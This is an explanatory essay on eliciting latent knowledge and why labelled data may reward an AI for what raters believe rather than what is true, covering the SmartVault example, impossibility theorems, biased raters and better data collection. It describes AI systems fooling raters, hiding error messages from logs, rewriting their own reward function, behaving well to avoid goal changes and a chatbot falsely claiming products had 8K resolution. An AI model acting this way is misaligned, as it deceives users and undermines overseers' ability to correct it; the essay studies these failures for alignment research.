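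To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which influence which. The two nets may use different variables. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". Training could then produce either of two reporters.

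The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's terms. It locates the diamond among the predictor's points in space and reports that the diamond is in the robber's bag.

The human simulator doesn't use those conclusions. It takes only the predicted video and the list of actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The person's conclusion is correct in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when the vault's AI finds a plan that fools people. In that case, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal.

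Why not add such cases to the training set? If the owners don't know that a case is one of them, they will label it "yes, still there", and that label penalises the direct translator. If they keep doubtful cases out, the tie remains. The missing arrow is what closes off any other outcome, since a label that favoured the direct translator would have to reflect the tampering without anybody having noticed it. (Christiano and colleagues go on to try several richer datasets, and argue that none of them solves the problem.)

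They accept that more cameras, and cameras that watch one another, would help. But they warn that this approach may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they would rather not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case. One could object that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net, as the one in their example does. They answer that a network could plausibly reason this way at least some of the time, so a method that fails here isn't good enough. This demanding standard limits what the example can prove. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that the data leave the matter open. They even find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator instead, because the predictor has already computed what is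 happening in the scene.

### Rewards for facts that nobody observed

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables, like Bayes nets, with extra nodes for an AI's decisions and the reward it receives.

In the introductory example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine, which nobody measured. The developers read the same reports, so they can reward a correct answer about temperature. They can only guess at the sunshine from the temperature, which lets them reward the AI for agreeing with their guess but not for being right. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward.

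Giving the developers more data doesn't necessarily help. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator everything it records, including the output of LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The operator receives the same measurements as the AI but can't interpret them, so still doesn't know the shapes of the objects around the drone.

Here, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. When developers can check the facts, rewarding true answers encourages honesty, because the AI does best by stating its own best guess. The difficulty is getting honest answers about sunshine by rewarding answers about temperature.

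Their impossibility theorem deals with an evaluator who rewards the answers that agree with the evaluator's own best guess. This evaluator makes no mistakes on any of the training distributions but does make mistakes somewhere outside them. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an "evaluation simulator", their broader term for a human simulator, instead of an honest AI. (If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, a companion theorem makes the simulator certain.)

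The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator will give. On every training distribution, the same behaviour is best for both goals. Training will therefore never correct an AI that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere, and the AI will give wrong answers wherever the evaluator would.

The theorem assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent" between AIs that do equally well on the training distributions, meaning that it could produce any of them for all the developers know. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because if training might produce any of these AIs, it might produce the wrong one. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it doesn't apply to a training method with a known preference for direct translation. Friedl and colleagues leave the indifference condition out of the one-sentence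 version in their abstract, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. The abstract does say that the theorem covers training strategies that depend only on an AI's behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that inspects the network's internal computations.

Their other assumptions favor the developers. The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers to exactly one variable, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world.

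### Three sources of misaligned goals

Training shapes the goals of AIs that plan and act, as well as the answers that networks give. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from the rule of thumb that, other things equal, an AI is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. It then gives three reasons why a goal that nobody wants might be consistently correlated with reward.

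One reason is that the rewards may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If supervisors often reward an AI on the basis of false beliefs, it may learn the goal of being convincing, because that gets more reward than telling the truth. In a small example from 2017, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

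An AI might also become fixated on the feedback mechanism, aiming at the reward number its supervisor records or the loss variable in the training program, as Yudkowsky's AI might aim at the button. Ngo and colleagues note that this could happen even if the rewards were never wrong, since controlling the mechanism would bring high reward whatever it was built to measure. In a 2025 update, they cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models that had been rewarded for milder kinds of cheating occasionally later rewrote their own reward function.

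The last is correlation between reward and other features of the world. The agent that gathered useless keys had learned one such correlation. Ngo and colleagues expect that a wider range of tasks would remove many of them, though some might survive. Money, tools and computing power help with many real tasks, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues compare this to how evolution gave people a taste for social approval because approval correlated with having descendants.

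Training an AI on a wider range of tasks would do little to correct consistently wrong rewards if the same supervisors rated the new tasks with the same false beliefs. It would also do little to keep the AI from fixating on the mechanism that delivers its rewards, because every training task has such a mechanism.

Resource acquisition is a more hopeful case. It correlates with success systematically, because the world produces the same correlation in task after task, but labels can still separate the two. Suppose a user asks an AI to book a cheap train ticket, and it also opens a line of credit in their name. A supervisor who notices will give it a low rating, and that label favours "do what the user asked" over "acquire resources". The developers would need enough tasks of this kind, and supervisors who can see what the AI acquired.

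Ngo and colleagues also describe how almost any long-term goal could become correlated with reward. An AI that understands its own training might behave well because good ratings lead people to trust it and leave its goals unchanged. Good behaviour would then serve harmless and harmful goals equally, however varied the tasks, as long as the AI expects its supervisors to notice misbehaviour.

### Preferences and biases

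A rater who prefers longer answers may like length for its own sake, and better information would not change that preference. Or the rater may want accuracy and wrongly take length as a sign of it. A helpful AI should write at length in the first case and ignore length in the second, but the ratings are the same in both, so they cannot show which case applies.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. What an observer can learn is the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation. The two parts have to produce it:

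p(R) = π

The observer in their proof knows the person's policy π completely, so watching the person in more situations would add nothing. Every reward function R still fits, because some planner produces π from R. For instance, a planner can ignore R and output π regardless. Whatever an AI does to try to serve this person, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

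The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and they show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
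- The person is perfectly irrational and wants to avoid everything they do.

Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy takes a million bits, no explanation can be much shorter. Each of the absurd explanations consists of the policy plus a few simple instructions, so it is only slightly longer than that program.

Preferring simpler explanations also can't separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, then so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. These two reversals add almost nothing to the program's length.

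Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the two hands decide who gets the money. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two goals are exact opposites, but she calls in both cases.

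The proofs assume a finite set of actions, a policy without randomness, and a programming language in which the instructions they treat as short are actually short. The last condition is needed because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with psychological evidence, such as differences between cultures, and even within one person, over what counts as rational.

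People do work out one another's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and would like to find a minimal set to build into AI systems. So the theorem shows that behaviour, which includes labelling, and a bias towards simplicity are not enough to learn preferences, but not that learning them is impossible.

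### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues consider a case where the rater's reasoning is known and the only problem is that the rater doesn't see everything. In their example, an assistant installs software for a user, who sees only a log of the results. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to the command.

The user compares two logs, o and o′, and picks the one that seems better. Let G be the true value of each course of events, and B the table of the user's beliefs, which gives the probability of each course of events for each log that the user might see. Then

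P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β · [ (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) ] )

Here (B·G)(o) is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how probable the user thinks it is after reading log o. The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. If the user could see everything, enough comparisons would reveal G except for a constant that doesn't affect what the assistant should do.

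When the user sees only the log, standard training treats the user's opinion of the log as the value of what happened. Lang and colleagues study the case where each course of events always gives the same log. They compare a policy that is best according to the user's impressions but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not according to those impressions. They prove that the first policy must leave the user with a more inflated view of the results, for example by hiding errors, or sacrifice real value to avoid being underrated, or both. A student makes the second mistake by spending a whole meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

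Suppose, then, that the developers know the user's beliefs exactly, build them into the training, and collect infinitely many comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that this can still fall short. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Say the user thinks the two equally probable, and compare two sets of values (the numbers are made up):

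| | Value of success with messages on | Value of success with messages suppressed | Average, as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user really wants | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| A rival account | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Every choice the user makes depends on the 8. A trillion comparisons would measure the 8 very precisely but would not show how it divides into two. An assistant trained on the rival account would routinely suppress error messages.

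Their theorem states exactly which rivals survive. A set of values G̃ fits all the user's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that meets two conditions. It must leave every one of the user's belief-weighted averages as it was, as the change from (10, 6) to (0, 16) does. It must also be a change that some reward function could produce by giving points to individual states and adding them up. If no change except zero meets both conditions, the comparisons settle the matter.

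Labels do sometimes separate the concepts, as in a second example, where the assistant can pad the log with needless detail and the conditions rule out every rival. Lang and colleagues ran both examples in four settings with a simulated user. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three settings. In one of those three, the theory still predicted an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success there to luck.

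Lang and colleagues assume a single user with fixed values who chooses in a mathematically convenient way. They call this optimistic, since real people are less orderly. Assuming that the user's beliefs are known exactly is even more optimistic. They prove that small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors about the values when the ambiguity is zero, but the proof doesn't cover other cases.

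### Modelling what the rater believes

The partial successes suggest a reply to the whole argument. A label is evidence about what the rater values in the situation the rater believes occurred. If developers know what the rater believed, they can treat the label as a rating of that situation instead of as a rating of what really happened.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In the claw example, a rater gives a high score to a claw that is merely in front of the ball, and ordinary training then rewards being in front of the ball. If the developers know that the rater believed the claw was holding the ball, they can use the mistaken label to infer that holding the ball is good, and reward that instead. The conditional independence still holds, because the label alone doesn't favour the truth. The extra information comes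 from the model of the rater's beliefs.

Nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated environment, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the claw holds the ball". Each feature ω has a value R(ω) to the rater. An observation o gets the score

score(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

where the sum runs over the features and ε(o, ω) is how strongly the rater believes feature ω to be present. The true value of what happened is the same sum with the real strength of each feature, λ(ω), in place of the believed one.

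Each score gives an equation in which the values R(ω) are the unknowns. Suppose that in every video the rater believes "the claw holds the ball" and "the claw lifts the ball" to the same degree. Then the scores determine only the combined value of holding and lifting. One video in which the rater believes that the claw holds the ball without lifting it gives a second equation, which is enough to find the two values separately. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that could really occur can be written as a weighted sum of the beliefs that the observations produce. The rater's beliefs can be false, as long as they vary enough to meet this condition.

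To use this, developers need to know the rater's beliefs, ε. They can't learn them from the same ratings, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would return, and a high score might reflect either a strong belief in a feature with little value or a weak belief in a valuable one. Lang and Forré partly relax the requirement. A rougher model is enough if its features translate into the rater's by a linear formula that is also consistent with the rater's beliefs, and if the rougher model leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model. This proposal is preliminary, and their theoretical paper reports no experiment with it.

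Developers also need λ, the features that were actually present, including some that the rater couldn't detect. In the SmartVault, they would have to read from the AI's internals whether the diamond is on its pedestal, which is what the direct translator is meant to do. Modelling the rater's beliefs therefore helps most when developers can later reconstruct the facts that the rater didn't know.

### Four linked pairs

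Labels can fail to separate concepts even when no person assigns them. When an automatic test suite grades programs, a program's correctness affects its grade only through its behaviour on the inputs the suite tries. Once you know that behaviour, knowing whether the program is correct on all other inputs doesn't help predict the grade, so grading a million more programs with the same suite can't favour "correct" over "passes these tests". A new test might separate the two, but adding one changes the feedback process.

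| Intended concept | Rival | What links them | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Approval | Raters approve of what seems good to them | Advice that pleases the rater and does harm later |
| Truth | The rater's belief | Raters can report only what they believe | A false claim that the rater finds convincing |
| Correct code | Passing the tests | The grade depends only on the inputs that the tests try | A program that fails on an untested input |
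| Reality | The camera image | Viewers know the room only through the camera | A fake diamond on the pedestal |

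## When does more data favour the rater's judgment over the truth?

More data favours the rater's judgment when the rater makes mistakes that the network can predict, and real raters do make mistakes. "Looks like a strawberry to User2" then fits the labels better than "strawberry", and its advantage grows with each new batch of labels. If User2 never made a mistake during training, the two concepts would fit the labels equally well, however much data there was.

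### Later links fit better

Yudkowsky imagines that User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries, farms or even User2's beliefs explains that label. To predict such labels, a network would have to account for banana peels on the control room floor. "Whatever presses the button" therefore fits the labels even better than "looks like a strawberry to User2".

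The same holds all along the chain from the farm to the button. A concept from late in the chain already reflects earlier events, because being shaped like a strawberry is one of the things that lead to a button press. It can also reflect a slip that happens after the fruit is on the pedestal, which a concept from early in the chain can't. For an AI that understands the whole chain, the button press is always the best predictor of the labels.

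Letting the AI experiment would make things worse. To find out whether the label refers to strawberries or to button presses, it could press the button while the pedestal is empty. It would then get a positive label, which is evidence for button presses. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI instead describe the rival concepts to people and ask which they meant.

The problem might also appear late. An AI could learn something close to "strawberry" during development and switch to the better-fitting concept only once it understands User2's psychology.

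Yudkowsky worries that if the developers forbid the AI to use any model of User2, the forbidden information would come back inside the permitted concept. The AI might define "strawberry" by properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a description of what fools User2. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, though, and suggests capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough. He also proposes a toy experiment with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and a button that the learner can press for itself.

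Six years later he gave the argument a more general form in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The concept that best predicts their answers must therefore also predict their errors, including the high scores they give to things that fool them. Because the errors come from the raters, a better learning algorithm wouldn't change this.

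Item 20 also claims that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth points out that this is a separate claim about what happens if an AI optimises hard for the ratings. It doesn't settle whether training on labelled examples of happy people would produce such an AI.

Wentworth also gives everyday examples of predictable error. Queues might take up 95% of his day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. He recalls that people underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a serious injury. If raters scored descriptions of days by how they remember similar days, they would give queues too little weight every time, and a million more ratings would contain the same mistake.

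### What a predictable mistake costs

Such mistakes add up quickly. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions, and one in a hundred touches on a popular misconception they all share. They always get those questions wrong and all the others right.

One way to predict their labels is to use the truth and treat the mistakes as random noise, which means giving the true answer a probability of 99%. In information theory, recording an event takes log₂(1/p) bits if the predictor gave it probability p. A label that matches the truth then costs about 0.0145 bits, and a mistaken label costs about 6.64 bits. The average is

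0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per label

Another way is to model what the raters believe, misconceptions included. The labels then cost almost nothing, but the model itself takes longer to describe. Say it needs 10,000 extra bits, which is about 1,250 characters of plain text. The principle of minimum description length ranks explanations by their own length plus the length of the data encoded with their help. For n labels, where K is the length of the truth-based predictor, the totals are

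truth plus noise: K + 0.081 · n

model of the raters: K + 10,000 + almost nothing

The totals are equal at about 124,000 labels, about 1,240 of them mistaken. The truth is the shorter explanation when there are fewer labels, but beyond that point the model of the raters is shorter, and more data of the same kind widens the gap.

Random mistakes have no such effect. Suppose the raters have no misconceptions but misread one question in a hundred at random. The truth-based predictor still needs 0.081 bits per label. A model of the raters needs just as many because it can't predict which questions they will misread, so more data never offsets its extra 10,000 bits.

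The crossing point depends on how often the raters make predictable mistakes and on how much longer their model is than the truth-based predictor:

| Share of labels that are predictable mistakes | Bits saved per label | Labels needed if the rater model costs 10,000 extra bits | Labels needed if it costs 100 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 210 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 | 1,240 |
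| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 | 8,770 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 6.8 million | 68,000 |

This is a problem for the case for rich data. These raters' labels differ from the truth on one example in a hundred, so the idealised learner from the counting argument would, on average, discard the truth after about a hundred examples.

In practice, gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, lowers the loss in small steps from wherever the network starts, and does not minimise description length. The 0.081 bits is a difference in loss, so it can influence training from the first batch, but the network need not start copying the raters at 124,000 labels. It might do so much earlier, or never.

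The example also leaves out a compromise between the two predictors. If the mistakes can be described as briefly as Yudkowsky expects, a network could learn "the truth, except on these misconceptions". If the list of exceptions takes 200 bits, this rule overtakes the plain truth after about 2,500 labels and fits the labels as well as the full model of the raters does. It would also be much less worrying, because on an unfamiliar topic it would still give the true answer, while the full model would give the raters' answer. The full model beats the list only if the raters keep making new kinds of predictable mistakes, each adding an exception to the list.

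The figure of 10,000 bits, however, may be far too high. Christiano and colleagues point out that the SmartVault's predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. They think this is almost inevitable if the two are trained together. A language model trained on human-written text has presumably also learned a lot about what people believe. The only extra bits needed would then be those that point to a model the network already has, as in the last column of the table. If pointing to the raters' beliefs takes no more bits than pointing to the truth, even one predictable mistake is enough to make the data favour the raters' judgment.

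### How many mistakes are too many?

Christiano and colleagues write that any human mistake favours the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator copies it. In an appendix on data errors, they add that preventing this would in some sense require raters to make no systematic errors.

Christiano and colleagues, however, consider flawed data a smaller obstacle than Yudkowsky does, partly because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect data. They would rather find a training method that favours honest answers over the human simulator when both fit the data equally well. Such a method would also work despite some mistakes in the labels. If it needed only 10,000 examples, for instance, it could work with any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, since the training set would then probably contain no mistakes. If it needed a billion examples, the raters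 could make only about one mistake in a billion. They think even this might be achievable with enough care, though checking every label that carefully could be too expensive.

They suggest several ways to get closer. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary habits in how people phrase answers don't count. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, and raters could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter, and recheck or discard them.

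Rechecking works if people can recognise a mistake once someone points it out. That is plausible for a slip or an overlooked detail, but less so for a misconception that every rater would defend on a second look. The second AI would also have to be both right and persuasive.

### Wentworth's window

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how flawed labels might still lead a network to the intended concept. He assumes that any data about what people want come from a process that only approximates human values. If the data are noisy enough to be consistent with both human values and that process, a network that already has a simple representation of human values could score well by using it. If the noise also kept the network from working out how the developers collected the data, the network might never discover that modelling the collection process fits the data better.

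The data would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal the details of how they were collected. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

The description-length example shows how noise could open a window in which the truth is the better explanation. Suppose the raters share their misconceptions as before, but each label also has a 20% chance of flipping at random. A shared mistake is now hard to tell from a random flip, so modelling the raters saves only about 0.012 bits per label. If modelling them takes 10,000 extra bits, the point at which it gives the shorter description moves from 124,000 labels to about 845,000. A few hundred labels could still be enough to pick out one concept from a million, provided each other concept disagrees with it on about half the cases. The window lies between those few hundred labels and the 845,000. Training the raters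 to make fewer random slips would narrow it unless the training also corrected their misconceptions.

Wentworth's personal estimate is a 10–20% chance of alignment by this route if the network has a simple representation of human values. His overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference, so the route depends on people trying several objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to behave well. The developers would then be acting as raters, and their selection could favour AIs that merely look well behaved, which is the original problem.

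Tyre noticed during the dialogue that his hopes depend on a similar window. He wants an AI to generalise from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to a broad rule against violating people's bodies. But if it generalises further, to the process that produced all its ratings, every example reinforces the pursuit of high ratings. He thought the simpler rule might take hold early, before the AI could model the rating process in detail. Wentworth replied that the more general an AI's intelligence is, the less its behaviour would depend on such simple urges.

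Two reviews of *Alignment By Default* raise further doubts. One reviewer distinguishes what an ideal philosopher would conclude about human values from what people ordinarily mean by "human values". The reviewer couldn't recognise the ideal version even from ten examples. The everyday version would be easy to learn from text, but it is full of contradictions and nobody should want an AI to maximise it. The reviewer thinks 10% is much too high. Wentworth partly agreed. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are.

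The other reviewer restates the argument in terms of learning theory. A network needs fewer labels to learn a rule for labels if that rule is short to describe given what the network has already learned about the world. But the network still needs some labels, and the developers still need a correct account of how those labels relate to human values.

This restatement also suggests why the window might be narrow. Pre-training that makes human values easy to describe probably makes raters easy to describe too, since raters are also part of the world. The window depends on one being much easier to describe than the other, and Wentworth's essay doesn't estimate the difference.

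### Measuring real labelling errors

The example assumed that every mistake was predictable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates real mistakes by three sources. Some errors come from the item, as when two people both label a false claim that coffee cures depression "unverifiable". Others come from the person, as when somebody without medical knowledge repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D. The rest come from the moment, as when a distracted person gets an easy question about Venus wrong that they had previously answered correctly. A network could learn to predict the item errors from the item alone. It would need information about the rater to predict the personal errors, and the momentary errors would look random to it.

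Chew and colleagues applied this scheme to an existing data set in which four annotators judged, for each of 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the combined labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The team counted any departure from the consensus as an error.

Errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds, compared with 0.30 between people and 0.22 between trials. Surface features such as sentence length hardly predicted errors, but ambiguity did. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. For a typical pair of sentences, this means the chance of an error was about 35% if the item was ambiguous and about 6% if it wasn't. This comparison is partly circular, because the team used the annotations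 to identify ambiguous items.

So the errors were very unevenly spread, but that doesn't show how much a network would gain by modelling the raters. If ambiguity only makes errors more likely, without favouring a particular wrong answer, a predictor based on the truth could do just as well by expecting more noise on ambiguous items. Treating the consensus as correct also hides the errors that matter most to Yudkowsky's argument. If all four people shared a misconception, their answer would become the consensus and count as correct. Measuring such errors would require a source of truth other than the raters.

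The results also depend on who decides whether a label is wrong. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the variation between items almost disappeared (standard deviation 0.05). The variation between people rose to 1.19, though four people are too few to measure this well. Many of the "errors" on ambiguous items may have been readings that the raters would still defend.

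The usual tests can also miss shared errors. In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) planted the same systematic errors in the training labels and the labels used to check the result. Their models seemed to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. The paper gives few details of the method, and one of its two authors works for a data-labelling company, but the result is what you would expect if a network learns the errors and the developers then grade it against them.

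Cook and Klawa also describe Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), who found that, on average, more than 3% of the labels in widely used test sets were wrong. By their account, larger models often looked more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce systematic flaws in the labels. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable learners will follow the labelling process more closely.

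A network can learn to reproduce errors and still represent the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. The task still required these models to track the truth, because they had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent. Labels from raters who share a misconception in every context would not create that requirement, though the network might still have learned the truth in pre-training.

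## Can better-chosen data separate approval from goodness?

As long as the labels reflect only what User2 believes, they can't favour the truth over that belief. But developers decide who does the labelling, what the labellers see and when they see it. For example, letting User2 bite into each object would reveal which strawberries are plastic. So perhaps no data could separate approval from goodness, or perhaps nobody has yet collected the data that would. The answer depends on how developers can change the labelling and which errors each change would leave in place.

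### Asking with examples and asking in words

Testing a case where two concepts differ can fail to show which one somebody means. It misleads an AI that presses the button itself, and Yudkowsky points out that it can also fail when the AI leaves the button to User2 and uses a plastic copy to test "strawberry" against "looks like a strawberry to User2". If the copy is poor, User2 doesn't press the button, which fits both concepts. If it fools User2, the button press is evidence for the wrong concept. The AI could repeat this with a thousand convincing fakes and become more confident in the wrong answer each time.

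Yudkowsky imagines adding a second person, User3, who watches for fakes and can press an override button to tell the AI that an object wasn't really a strawberry. This gives correct labels for the fakes that fool User2 but not User3. It doesn't help with fakes that fool both. Yudkowsky adds that the AI might model User3 too, and then manipulate or bypass them.

The alternative is to ask about the concepts in words. The AI could ask User2, "Do you want a plastic object that you would mistake for a strawberry?" User2 can say no even if they couldn't spot such an object, because they learn from the question that it is plastic. Yudkowsky also suggests describing a hypothetical case in detail from several views, which for the plastic strawberry could include a cross-section.

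Asking in words works because the description gives User2 a fact that the webcam doesn't show. The method therefore depends on the AI describing its plan honestly and completely, since an AI that left out the word "plastic" would get a different answer. It also depends on people understanding the description. User2 knows what plastic is, but might have no opinion about a plan that relies on physics nobody has discovered. Even a clear answer only informs the developers, who must still train the AI to act on it.

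Yudkowsky mentions the more cautious option of keeping the AI close to cases people have already approved. If User1 always bought strawberries from one supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop. Such an AI rarely reaches a case where the concepts differ, but it also can't do much that people haven't already done.

### Labels from somebody who knows more

Experts can correct labels that novices got wrong, but correcting a random sample may not be enough. If novice raters share a misconception about one question in a hundred, they make 10,000 predictable mistakes in a million labels. Experts who relabel a random tenth of the set correct about 1,000 of these and leave 9,000. A predictor that copies the novices then disagrees with only about 1,000 labels, so it still fits the data better than one that uses the truth, which disagrees with about 9,000.

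To reverse this, the experts would have to correct more than half of the 10,000 mistakes. That is only about 0.5% of the labels, but the experts can't find the mistakes by checking where novices disagree, because the novices all give the same wrong answer. It would be simpler to throw away the 900,000 labels that no expert has checked. Less data is better here because the remaining 100,000 labels don't contain the misconception, although they do contain any misconceptions that the experts share.

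Another approach is to plant errors, so that whoever planted them knows the right label. Christiano and colleagues begin their series of richer datasets for the SmartVault this way. A trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool the people watching the video. The operator then labels the case, knowing whether the diamond is still there.

They give an example in which the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, any of which a person could find by looking for it. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan that exploits number 9. An observer who reviews the plan thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that the plan uses them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. (If the observer picks three at random, the chance of including number 9 is 3%.) A human simulator that copies this observer says that the diamond is safe, and the operator's label marks that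 answer as wrong. The direct translator gives the right answer, so this label, unlike most labels, favours the truth over what an observer believes.

However, the operator found the plan by ordinary human reasoning and could explain it to the observer in a few minutes. So Christiano and colleagues describe a new rival, a reporter that reasons with human concepts but much more thoroughly than any one person. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. It fails only when the operator's trick fools the AI's own predictor, and the direct translator fails then too, so the two reporters are tied again on this richer dataset.

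Approval and goodness would diverge if the vault's AI exploited something missing from human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through an effect in its transistors, under conditions that look innocent to people. No operator could have planted such an attack, so although planted errors expose problems that observers overlook, they can't expose ones that nobody knows how to look for.

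### Waiting for the outcome

Some things that nobody can judge today are obvious a week later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, but the shopper could learn the features only by asking. In training, a larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and rated the chatbot.

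When the rating came at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the three products had it, when none did. In the other version of the training, the simulated shopper gave a rating only after learning how the purchase had turned out. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that no product had 8K resolution.

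Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try the two kinds of chatbot. True utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
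| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were too similar to distinguish these chatbots, and if anything were higher for the worse one. After a short delay, the ratings differed by more than a point. The same people, with the same preferences, gave both sets of ratings, so only what they knew had changed.

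The outcomes in training were simulated, but Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the shopper's hopes. A model that can mislead a shopper could also predict the outcome wrongly and so mislabel a case, but flattery doesn't make such errors any more favourable to the chatbot.

Delaying a rating helps only if the rater eventually learns the truth. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could have kept its high rating. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple query may not be enough to simulate a long process with many stages. A shopper finds out about screen resolution on the first evening, but the harm from bad pension advice might take thirty years to show, and the customer might never connect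 the loss with the advice. In the SmartVault, next week's video is no more informative than today's if the fake diamond is still on its pedestal, but having a jeweller examine the diamond would help.

### Checking answers by program

Even in programming, where a test suite can label code by running it, the labels depend on whoever wrote the tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used to train models that repair software. Each task has a real project, a written problem report (the "issue"), and hidden tests taken from the change that originally solved the problem. The model earns a reward only if its repair passes every test.

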